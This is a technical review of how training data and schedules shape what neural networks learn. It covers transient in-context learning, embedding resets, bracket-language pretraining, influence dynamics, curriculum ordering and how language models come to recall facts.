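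The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if it doesn't last. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could succeed, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network fully trained on the usual data.

That second layer could have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on prompts like those in the mixed test. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not. Apparently, the network builds a component that in-context learning can use while it is forming the mixed strategy, and that component later becomes too specialised.

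The mixed strategy, however, does not need in-context learning. When the researchers blocked in-context learning by stopping first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, the mixed strategy formed on nearly the same schedule. They call the relationship between the two "coopetition", a borrowed word that blends cooperation and competition. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also suggests that partly learned in-weights solutions may help in-context learning. In its experiments with fresh training data in every pass, 19 of 20 networks trained on an imbalanced curriculum learned an in-context solution that generalised.

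### Making in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues summarised their explanation in a small mathematical model. Four lists of numbers stand for parts of the network. The lists b and c are the shared second layer, a is the first-layer part for in-context learning, and d is the first-layer part for the mixed strategy. Gradient descent adjusts all four to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = (E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{mixed}} + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

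Both errors depend on b and c, but the first also depends on a and the second on d. Because the model multiplies the two errors, reducing either one lowers the loss. But if only the in-context error reaches zero, a loss of μ times the other error remains, so a positive μ gives the mixed strategy a lasting advantage. The final term increases the loss when the model keeps both a and d. Since d has 160 numbers and a has only 20, d takes longer to learn.

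With μ = 0.1, the model learned *a* first and then lost it as *d* developed, just as in-context learning forms and fades in the transformer. With μ = 0, the model kept the faster strategy permanently. This suggested that in-context learning would last if the data removed its disadvantage.

The researchers reasoned that in-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, whereas the mixed strategy matches a drawing to a fixed label. They made the relevant image in the prompt identical to the query, and in-context learning then formed and stayed. Every class still had 20 drawings, so the mixed strategy was no easier. With the same change in the 12-layer setup from 2023, in-context learning showed no sign of declining, although the comparison run with ordinary data had not completely lost it either.

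This is a good example of using an understanding of the mechanism to choose data. The researchers did not force the network to use context, since the mixed strategy could still solve the task, and they did not need susceptibilities to find the change. However, the mechanism that lasts may be narrower, because a network trained this way only has to find an exact duplicate of the query, not another drawing of the same character.

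The results also depend on the architecture. The two-layer network developed in-context learning only if it learned its own representation of each position in the prompt. In networks with MLPs trained on only five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then returned, so the researchers avoided claims about how such networks would eventually behave.

### Resetting the embeddings for part of training

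Another approach is to keep erasing what the network memorises. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) does this with the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. The paper studies structural in-context learning, which works even if a token's embedding contains no information. For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word before.

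This ability also fades. In BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words, Anand and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal vectors. For tokens with random embeddings, the classifier's accuracy rose early in the models' training and then dropped to chance. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights lost the ability to complete syllogisms that contained an unseen token, while it kept improving on those with familiar tokens.

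They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 10,000 words. A network could identify a word as a noun or adjective from its place in the sentence or by memorising it. One word in ten could be either, which gave context a slight advantage. With ordinary training, structural in-context learning disappeared under every word distribution they tried. On highly skewed data, the networks then failed on rare words, which they had neither memorised nor learned to identify from context. L2 regularisation did not fix this.

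The researchers next gave all the words new random embeddings every 1,000 steps, a method called active forgetting that others had developed to help models adapt to new languages. The resets act on the weights, but they affect the rest of the network much as rewriting the text in an unknown vocabulary would. Each reset erases whatever the embeddings stored, but a strategy based on sentence structure survives. The networks became nearly perfect on unseen words but could no longer store anything useful in the embeddings.

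Stopping the resets after a certain number of steps gave the networks both abilities, because the embeddings of common and rare words then develop differently. A common word's embedding receives many updates and soon stores the word's class. A rare word's embedding receives few, so it stays similar to the random vectors the network has already learned to handle. Anand and colleagues found that the embeddings of common nouns and adjectives had separated into groups, while those of rare ones had not. A longer period of resets made the networks rely more on context for familiar words. A very short period only sometimes preserved structural in-context learning.

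The same schedule worked on a version of Chan and colleagues' task that used tokens instead of images. In this version, the researchers reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps.

They used a milder version on GPT-2 Large, which had already finished pretraining. While fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, they temporarily replaced about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with familiar tokens fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on unseen tokens stayed far below the 50% expected from guessing.

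To use this method, the researchers had to search for a suitable reset interval and stopping point. Even then, the small networks handled mainly random embeddings that resembled those used in the resets. It is also uncertain how long the balance lasts. These networks mastered the artificial language in under 60,000 steps, but in the main setup of the 2023 image experiments, in-context learning had not yet peaked after 500,000.

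### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

The image experiments suggest that in-context learning fades because another strategy eventually reaches a lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar change in a task where both solutions are known exactly, and related the change to the LLC.

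Each sequence contains 16 pairs of an input x and an output y. The input is a list of eight numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, written t, are the task. They stay the same within a sequence, and the network has to work them out from the earlier pairs to predict the next output. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random, and every training sequence used one of them. M is the task diversity.

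Ridge regression estimates the task from the pairs in the prompt, with a mild preference for small weights:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{T}Y$$

Here X and Y contain the earlier inputs and outputs, and σ² = 0.125 is the variance of the noise. The alternative is to memorise the M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

$$\hat t_{\text{special}} = \frac{\sum_m p_m t_m}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad p_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^{T}x_j)^2\Big)$$

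Suppose inputs are single numbers, the training tasks are t = 1 and t = 3, and the prompt contains one pair, x = 1 and y = 1.8. Ridge regression estimates t as 1.8/1.125 = 1.6. The specialised solution estimates about 1.08, because the pair fits t = 1 much better than t = 3. The specialised estimate is likely to be better if the sequence comes from a training task, but ridge regression is better if it comes from a new task, such as t = 1.8.

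Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights and tested them on new tasks throughout training:

| Number of training tasks | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Very few | the specialised solution, directly |
| 16 to 128 | first close to ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
| 182 and 256 | ended between the two |
| 362 or more | ridge regression, which it kept |

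In the second row, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose, so the networks gained an ability to generalise and then lost it.

The researchers explain this with the free-energy formula, which multiplies a difference in loss by n and a difference in LLC by log n. For any finite number of tasks, the specialised solution has the lower loss. With many tasks to memorise, it should also have the higher LLC. The posterior then concentrates on ridge regression when n is small and on the specialised solution when n is large. For instance, if the specialised solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC higher by 20, the switch happens when 0.01n = 20 log n, at about n = 19,800. Adding tasks reduces the difference in loss. If it falls to 0.001 and the LLCs stay the same, the switch happens at about n = 248,000.

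With very few tasks, the specialised solution should have both lower loss and lower LLC than ridge regression, so training should not pass through ridge regression first. With very many tasks, the preference may change too late in training to matter.

The measurements partly confirm this account. The gap in loss between the two ideal solutions shrank as M increased. The estimated LLC of the specialised networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the temporary solution first appeared. But the estimate unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the specialised solution.

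The results also differ from the formula at high diversity. The formula predicts that networks will eventually abandon ridge regression for every finite M, but those with 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether these networks had too little capacity, training or remaining ability to change, or whether gradient descent really differs from the posterior here. The formula describes a posterior given n examples, and treating training time as n is only an analogy.

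*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that training moves the network towards the memorising solution all along. The general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so a network that has learned only the simpler part appears to generalise. The temporary ability would then be a form of underfitting, which doesn't require a contest between two separate solutions. This can't fully explain the image task, because the first-layer heads there changed what they attended to.

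The LLC and shared-component accounts are compatible. Making the images identical probably removed most of the difference in loss, and the posterior would then be less likely to shift away from in-context learning. But Singh and colleagues did not measure the LLC in their networks. The LLC also doesn't explain why in-context learning was hard to learn when it was the only strategy that worked, but the need to build the second layer does.

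### Whether the intervention has to continue

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues first trained a network on prompts that only the mixed strategy could solve, then switched to the usual bursty data. When they switched early, in-context learning appeared for a while and faded as before, but when they switched after the mixed strategy had fully formed, it never appeared. The initial prompts had a lasting effect because the bursty data also favoured the mixed strategy in the long run.

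A mechanism that the ordinary data do not favour probably needs continued support. The identical images and the L2 penalty both preserved in-context learning, but they stayed in place throughout training. The model with μ predicts that in-context learning would fade if the images became different again. Similarly, the explanation by Carroll and colleagues implies that if a network learned ridge regression from thousands of tasks, later training on only a few would favour specialisation. Suppression can also wear off, as when induction heads caught up after Chen and colleagues temporarily withheld the most helpful samples.

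With temporary forgetting, a brief intervention can be enough. After the resets stop, the network still benefits from using context for rare words, and common words no longer interfere because it can memorise them. Similarly, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a network that began shallow and gained layers during training seemed to keep both in-context and in-weights learning from its shallow stage. It is not known in either case whether the balance would survive training as long as the 50 million steps of the 2023 experiments. The other option, which Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023, is to stop training while the wanted mechanism is still dominant. This requires a test that can detect the mechanism, and it gives up any further reduction in loss that the replacement would have brought.

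## Interventions confined to early training

When Chen, Luo and Pan withheld the training samples that most helped induction heads, the heads formed late but ended up about as strong as usual. An early intervention might have a more lasting effect if it changes what a network learns first and later learning builds on that. Two experiments with language models are relevant to this possibility. In one, researchers discouraged a type of attention for the first few thousand training steps. In the other, researchers trained a model on strings of brackets before ordinary text.

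### Suppressing grammatical attention and releasing it

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. Earlier studies had found that some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one kind of grammatical link. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect the adjective "ugly" to its noun, "nests", and another might connect the object "nests" to its verb, "builds".

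To measure this, the researchers found, for each head and each word, the other word with the most attention to or from it, and treated that word as the head's prediction of the grammatical partner. For each kind of grammatical link, they kept the most accurate head. They then calculated the share of all links in 1,000 newspaper articles that these heads predicted correctly.

They tested the model's grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

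In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical attention jumped at the start of this period, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards. The order suggests that the heads support the grammar. But across 25 other BERT models that differed only in their seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at BLiMP, so the researchers tested the connection by intervening. They added a term to the loss:

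$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Big( \max_{\text{heads}} a_{ij} + \max_{\text{heads}} a_{ji} \Big)$$

Here L is the usual loss, a_ij is the attention from word i to word j, and the sum runs over all pairs of words that a parsing program marked as grammatically linked. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. In a temporary intervention, λ was 0.001 at the start and zero after a chosen number of steps. Every condition used the same text, so the experiment changed the training objective and not the data, and it is evidence only about timing.

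The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

With a permanent penalty, neither the jump in attention nor the jump in grammar appeared. This is better evidence than disabling heads in a finished model, which may fail only because the rest of the network has adapted to them. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, their model learned another way to copy, but here the model learned no full substitute within 100,000 steps. The penalty covers all attention between linked words, whether or not its use is grammatical, so some of the damage could come from losing other information. Rewarding grammatical attention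 left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse.

The benefit of brief suppression is doubtful. The loss was only 0.02 lower than normal, with a standard error of 0.01 on each average, and Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest test loss. The difference in BLiMP accuracy was not significant, and the other advantages were no longer significant in longer runs.

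However, the predictions of the briefly suppressed models remained different from those of ordinary models, by more than two ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other. Their internal representations diverged from those of ordinary models during the two jumps, then became more similar again. A short intervention at the start of training can therefore permanently change a network without making it better or worse.

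### When the release comes too late

The length of the suppression mattered a great deal. Under the penalty, the loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, well before the normal drop. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words and general content than on neighbouring words. Its predictions improved first when it could see long stretches of text and only later when it could see short ones, which supports this interpretation.

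When the researchers lifted the penalty well before this drop, grammatical attention formed sooner and more strongly than normal. With longer suppression, the jump in grammatical attention came later and was weaker, until there was no clear jump. Lifting the penalty during the drop produced the worst models by loss, BLiMP and a set of language-understanding tasks. Lifting it afterwards did less damage, but grammatical attention did not recover. Because lifting the penalty later also leaves less time to recover, the researchers compared all the models again 50,000 steps after lifting it and found much the same pattern.

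This looks like a critical period, a stage at which a network must learn something or lose the chance. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its introduction suggests that the early drop ends such a period, which fits the models whose restriction was lifted late. An appendix says that these phases would not count as critical periods because the models learn grammatical attention as soon as they are allowed to, which fits the models whose restriction was lifted early. The analysis stops at 300,000 steps, so the late group might still have recovered with much more training.

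### Starting with strings of brackets

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers first on a formal language, a set of strings defined by an exact rule, and then on web text. Their main experiments used a model with 160 million weights and 10,000 steps of web text, about 665 million tokens. The table shows the results for each formal language at its best first-stage length and for each control at 500 steps.

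| First stage | Sample string | Loss on web text | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| One type of bracket, nested (1-Dyck) | `((()))` | 3.760 | 71.7% |
| Many types, nested (k-Dyck) | `([{}])` | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| Many types, may cross (k-Shuffle Dyck) | `([{])}` | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Copying | `123123` | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random integers | | 3.798 | 71.2% |
| Other web text | | 3.754 | 71.0% |

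The language 1-Dyck uses the same nesting rule as the parenthesis task. In k-Shuffle Dyck, every closing bracket needs an earlier opening bracket of its own type, but the pairs may cross. In the sample string, the square bracket closes before the curly one that opened inside it.

Hu and colleagues expected a first stage of training to help if its language contained hierarchical links, like those between distant words in a sentence, and if transformers could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings. They used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, as a guide to which rules transformers can learn this well.

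Counting is enough to recognize k-Shuffle Dyck, because a string is valid if, for each bracket type, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the totals match at the end. After n opening brackets, this takes one count of about log n bits per bracket type. C-RASP can't express k-Dyck, in which brackets have to close in exactly the reverse of the order they opened. A reader therefore has to remember the whole sequence of opening brackets, which takes a number of bits proportional to n.

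All three bracket languages lowered the loss on web text. Copying did not lower it at any length, although it improved the prediction of word lists that occur twice in a text. This resembles what Sabry and Belz found when they added repeated snippets to natural text. Strings that matched k-Shuffle Dyck in the frequency of single symbols, pairs or triples, but did not follow its rule, worked less well than the real language, so these simple statistics don't explain the whole effect.

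The evidence for requiring hierarchy is stronger than the evidence for requiring expressibility in C-RASP. Copying, which has no hierarchy, did worse than the bracket languages. But k-Dyck, which is outside C-RASP, ended with a loss only 0.002 higher than k-Shuffle Dyck, and the reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.015. k-Shuffle Dyck's advantage was a shorter first stage, 500 steps instead of 1,000. For both languages, too long a first stage raised the final loss again.

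### How many tokens the brackets save

The largest test used a model with a billion weights. In the baseline run, the model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When it trained on k-Shuffle Dyck bracket sequences first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the bracket tokens, which is 33% fewer.

The brackets may not account for all of this benefit. In the smaller model, 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck replaced about 3,600 steps of web text, but a first stage of 500 steps on other web text replaced about 3,300. The content of the extra web text can't explain why it replaced nearly seven times its own length, so the schedule probably matters. Both stages began with a gradual increase in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), so two-stage models went through this warm-up twice. The final loss was only 0.013 lower with a first stage of brackets than with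 a first stage of web text. The brackets also improved BLiMP accuracy slightly, while the extra web text did not.

The training run was also short for a model of this size. Şahin and colleagues trained their billion-parameter models on about 25 times as much text. A head start from the first stage might matter less as training continues.

### Whether the first-stage heads stay in use

Hu and colleagues tested whether the network still relied on what it had learned from brackets. After the first stage, they used a pruning method to find the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting k-Shuffle Dyck. They then trained the complete network on web text. After that training, they replaced the output of each unselected head with its average.

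The network predicted web text better and scored higher on BLiMP with only the selected half of its heads than with a random half or the unselected half, but it still did worse than the complete network. Keeping only the selected heads hurt judgements about word forms more than judgements about sentence structure and meaning, as one would expect if these heads mainly track structure.

The heads that mattered for brackets therefore still mattered for English, but the test doesn't show that they perform the same computation. A head may stay important while its function changes, as in the image-label task, where the second layer was used for one strategy and then another. Comparing what the heads attend to before and after training on the web text would help show whether their function changed.

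Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, extended the idea to other data generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or merging two lists. Their models had up to 1.3 billion weights and trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens. Training first on this data improved on ordinary training, even when it added just 0.1% to 0.3% more tokens. The models then needed 55% of the original web text, 67% of the program code or 86% of the mathematics problems to reach the same loss as models trained without the first stage.

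These savings, which come from longer training runs, support the claim that a short first stage can help. They also suggest that the explanation by Hu and colleagues does not cover every case, because sorting helped with natural language even though a sorted list has no nested structure.

Jiang and colleagues studied what small two-layer transformers retain from the first stage of training by testing them on simple tasks, with ten seeds each. In one task, the network reads 30 key-value pairs and then has to give the value for one of the keys. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within each sequence of the best first-stage data for each task, the advantage disappeared, so the order of the symbols was essential.

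The effect also disappeared after shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The first stage of training therefore does more than put the weights in a convenient range.

They then transferred only the attention layers or only the MLPs from the first stage and reset everything else to random values. Transferring attention alone often worked better than transferring the whole network. After a first stage of copying, the model with only the attention layers transferred scored 80 percentage points higher on the key-and-value task than the one with everything transferred, so the MLPs had apparently learned something that interfered. This might be why copying didn't help when Hu and colleagues transferred the whole network, but finding a value in a list is a very different task from predicting web text.

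Jiang and colleagues report that in larger models, the attention layers mattered more for pure code and the MLPs more for natural language. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues tested may therefore be only part of what carries over. Both teams removed or transplanted parts of the network, which showed where useful structure is but did not identify the circuit that training on brackets or sorting produces.

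### How the same example can help and then hurt

A first stage of training can help if it is short and hurt if it is long, which suggests that the value of training data depends on what the network has already learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* by estimating the Bayesian influence function between pairs of examples throughout training.

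In the simplest case, a two-layer linear network learns the features of eight living things. It learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one species from another. Putting extra weight on the dog early in training helps the network learn about the sparrow, but doing so later makes it worse on the sparrow.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose that half of the eight items are animals and the network can't yet tell any of the items apart. For the feature "can move", it predicts 4/8 = 0.5 for all eight. Counting the dog twice raises this to 5/9, or about 0.56, which is closer to the right answer for a sparrow (1) but further from the right answer for a pine (0).

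At the next stage, the network separates animals from plants but treats all animals alike. For "has fur", it predicts 2/4 = 0.5 for every animal, and counting the dog twice raises this to 3/5 = 0.6. The right answer for a sparrow is 0, so the dog now does harm. (The extra weight also makes the sparrow furrier at the first stage, but the help outweighs this if animals share several features.)

Lee and colleagues also give a more general argument based on the posterior. During a transition, the posterior is divided between an old solution U, with probability π_U, and a new solution V, with probability π_V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts:

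$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U\,\mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_V}_{\text{within the solutions}} + \underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V\,(\ell_i^U-\ell_i^V)(\ell_j^U-\ell_j^V)}_{\text{between the solutions}}$$

In the last term, the losses are averages within each solution. A positive covariance means that extra weight on either example lowers the loss on the other. Suppose the new solution lowers both losses by 0.2. When the two solutions are equally probable, the last term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01. When one of them has a probability of 95%, the term is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0019. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and most strongly for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

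The harm to the sparrow has to come from the part within the solutions, as in the example with fur. The last term doesn't explain it, because learning to separate mammals from birds lowers the loss on both the dog and the sparrow. That makes the term positive, so the two should help each other.

To check the measurements, the researchers retrained the network without the dog, compared the losses throughout training, and found a similar pattern. This agreement is weaker evidence because they had chosen the sampler settings that best matched the retraining. However, a mathematical derivation for this network also gave a similar pattern.

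In another test, Lee and colleagues left out the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data. Leaving it out at around pass 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, and leaving it out at around pass 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the most sensitive period came earlier. They compared the losses only during those 100 passes, so the test shows that timing changes the immediate effect of an example, but not that the effect lasts.

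The influence of tokens also changed during training in a 14-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. At first, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated pairs on one another began to grow after 128 steps, peaked at about 30,000, and then declined.

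Lee and colleagues also trained a similar model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply while induction heads were forming. They then gave repeated pairs extra weight at different times. Adding the weight when the heads began to form sped up their formation significantly more than adding it earlier. Because this experiment changed the data and tracked a known mechanism, it is the most direct evidence here that the timing of a data intervention matters. The heads would have formed anyway, so the evidence is only about how soon they form.

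### Fixed weights and patterning during training

These results, like the earlier experiment with colliding particles, show that it is risky to calculate token weights only once, from a fully trained network, as Wang and Murfet did for induction heads. Such a network has also settled on one solution, so the term between the solutions, which would identify the examples that matter most in a transition, is nearly zero.

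The fixed weights worked anyway, and the Pythia measurements suggest a reason. Repeated pairs reinforce one another from very early on, so giving them extra weight helps for most of training. Brackets would be harder, because weights from the finished model would have the wrong sign at the start. Adding up an example's influence over many checkpoints doesn't solve this problem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, help at one stage and harm at another can cancel out. An example that matters a lot at both stages could therefore get a total near zero.

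Wang and Murfet use the term online patterning for measuring and adjusting repeatedly during training, which would avoid fixing the data weights in advance. They left it to future work, and the later experiments on reward models also fixed the weights before retraining. The timed reweighting by Lee and colleagues is closer to online patterning, but they chose which tokens to reweight by a definition of repetition rather than by inverting a matrix of susceptibilities.

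Online patterning would require a lot of computation, since ten measurements of the 3-million-weight model would take about 27 times as much as training it. Choosing a target would also be a problem, because the component that stood for the induction circuit came from networks that already had the circuit, and it may not exist in a network that hasn't formed one yet.

A compromise that takes less computation would be to measure influence at several checkpoints of one ordinary run and use the results to schedule the weights for later runs. If the schedule worked, it would become inaccurate, because speeding up a circuit also changes the stage at which each example helps. The weights could instead depend on a measure of progress that takes little computation, such as the induction score. In the model that Lee and colleagues trained, this score began to rise just before the influence did.

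The experiment on grammatical attention suggests a further risk. Susceptibilities should be largest during a transition, so an online method would have the most influence then and might change the data most. But Chen and colleagues got their worst BERT models when they changed the objective in the middle of a sudden drop in the loss. They switched off a penalty all at once, and a small change in the data may be much less disruptive. Anyone who tries online patterning could check this by making the same change before, during and after a transition and comparing the finished networks.

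## Reordering data in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so the order of the text determines which examples they learn from at each stage. A better order might help a model learn the same things sooner, perform better at the end of training, or learn a different mechanism. These outcomes are easy to confuse. If training stops early, a model that learns faster scores higher, even if a model trained on another order would have caught up later. Two models with equal scores may also use different mechanisms.

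### Sorting the same text in different ways

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens each. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and gave every model the same samples in one of four orders. One order was a single random shuffle. For the other three, they scored each sample and sorted from low to high. The scores were the average age at which people learn the sample's words, the average frequency of its words in English, and its verb variation:

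$$\text{verb variation} = \frac{\text{number of different verbs}}{\sqrt{\text{total number of verbs}}}$$

A sample with 100 verbs, 60 of them different, scores 60/10 = 6. The experiments also included models with a billion weights, but only for the random and verb orders.

Samples with higher scores tended to have a higher loss, so each curriculum ran roughly from easy to hard. But the kind of text also changed over the course of each curriculum. The scoring software gave a zero to any word missing from its lists. Program code and tables contain many such words, so much of the code came early. In the frequency order, medical abstracts were most common near the middle and general web pages came late. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of text type. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source to separate them.

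The order mattered most for small models late in training. With the random shuffle, their loss fell and then rose again. At about the same time, a few directions came to dominate the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each token. The sorted orders mostly prevented this in models with up to 160 million weights. In models with up to 70 million weights, they also made the gradients less noisy. At 410 million weights the differences were small, and at a billion there was no clear evidence of a lasting benefit.

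The sorted orders improved the final state of small models, but there is little evidence that they sped up learning. In runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders produced similar results.

As a control, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order for the model with 31 million weights. Accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than with the original order for most of training, and the late advantage disappeared. The output layer still ended in a much better state than with the random shuffle. The direction of the sorting therefore mattered for accuracy, but going from easy to hard can't be the whole reason the output layer ended in a better state. The reversed order also ended with text that has few verbs, such as code, which may explain part of the drop on benchmarks written in ordinary English.

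On BLiMP, the test of grammatical judgements used earlier, the effects varied by construction. The table shows two constructions that Elgaar and Amiri selected because the differences were large. One involves questions in which a word such as "what" stands for the object, and the other phrases such as "at least".

| Construction and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
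| Object questions, verb order | 54.6% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Object questions, random | 42.4% | 55.5% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| "At least" phrases, frequency order | 35.5% | 62.6% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 89.1% |
| "At least" phrases, random | 61.9% | 63.1% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

One curriculum can thus improve performance on one construction while another lowers it on a different one. But picking the largest differences from many tests makes chance results more likely, and the scores don't show whether the models used different mechanisms.

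### Shared phases of training

To find out whether the order changed the stages of training, Elgaar and Amiri computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their mean and variance and the average singular value of the weight matrices. They then fitted a single hidden Markov model with five states to the runs of the smallest networks under all four orders, with three seeds per order. The model assumes that a run is always in one of these hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and moves between them with fixed probabilities.

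Networks went through the same states under every data order, but spent different amounts of time in each. The frequency order kept them longer in one state, while the other two curricula kept them longer in another. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that a curriculum changes how long each phase lasts and which data the network sees during it, but doesn't create new phases.

The method partly builds in this result, because a joint fit uses one set of transition probabilities for all the orders. The orders could still have occupied different states, so the overlap is some evidence that training followed a similar course. Fitting each order separately and comparing the results would be a stricter test. Repeating the analysis on larger models would also help.

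Researchers can use such phases to see when the weights change broadly, which might help them time an intervention, but the phases reveal very little about mechanisms. For example, shuffling the weights doesn't change their mean or variance, yet it erased the benefit of the first training stage in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Singular values capture more of a matrix's structure, but a rotation can change what the matrix computes without changing them. Two networks could go through the same five phases and still learn different grammar rules.

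### The plateau before a model recalls facts

Researchers learn more from a phase when they can connect it to a circuit. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *How do language models learn facts?* for how a model recalls facts about invented people. Their main model was a transformer with 44 million weights. The facts were each person's date and place of birth, university, subject of study, employer and current city. Every biography stated these facts in newly chosen wording and order, and the tests used sentence patterns the model had not seen for that person.

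The model first learned which answers were possible. With 200 equally common universities, guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of log 200, or about 5.3, on the university. The loss stayed near this level for a long time, then fell as the model learned which facts belonged to which person. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

Earlier research suggests that transformers recall such facts in three steps. Attention in the first layer combines the parts of a name at its last token. The MLPs then use the combined name to look up facts about the person, and attention in the last layer moves the requested fact to the position where the model must output it. Without this last step, errors in the answer send little useful training signal back to the name, so the MLPs learn slowly.

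To test whether attention caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one training run, then restarted training from the same initial weights, replacing the model's attention patterns throughout with those that one saved checkpoint produced on the same text. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from late in the plateau helped more than earlier ones. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the first model was attending at that stage to words that indicate the type of fact, not to the name.

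This is good causal evidence that forming suitable attention patterns limits the speed of learning. The evidence that the final-layer step was the missing part is weaker. It is mainly that attention from the answer's position to the name rose gradually during the plateau.

### A schedule that begins with fewer people

If the plateau lasts until the recall circuit has formed, showing the model some people more often should shorten it, because a circuit learned from them can then work for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with Zipf distributions like those in the image-label experiments, where a higher exponent α makes the frequencies more uneven. In training runs of 16,000 steps, α values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau. Larger values lengthened it, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people. An uneven distribution also makes the model learn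 rare people slowly once the circuit exists.

The researchers therefore changed the distribution during training. They began with a subset of the people and then switched to the whole population, with everyone equally common. Suppose there are 64,000 people, and training takes 16,000 steps with 128 biographies each. One schedule within the range they tried spends the first 2,000 steps on 8,000 people. The average number of biographies per person is then:

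| Group | First 2,000 steps | Last 14,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the schedule | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| The 8,000 people in the first stage | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| The other 56,000 people | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The schedule shows the first group eight times as often while the circuit is forming, and the others lose only four biographies each. This is a good tradeoff if the early repetition ends the plateau sooner.

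The gains were especially large for big populations. With 128,000 people, the best schedule began with a large group and kept to it for a long time, so the researchers tested whether they could leave some people out. They trained another model on only 83,000 people. It recalled 97.7% of the facts about those people, or 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000, compared with 94.9% for the model trained with the schedule. These data-distribution experiments used one seed each, but the difference is large.

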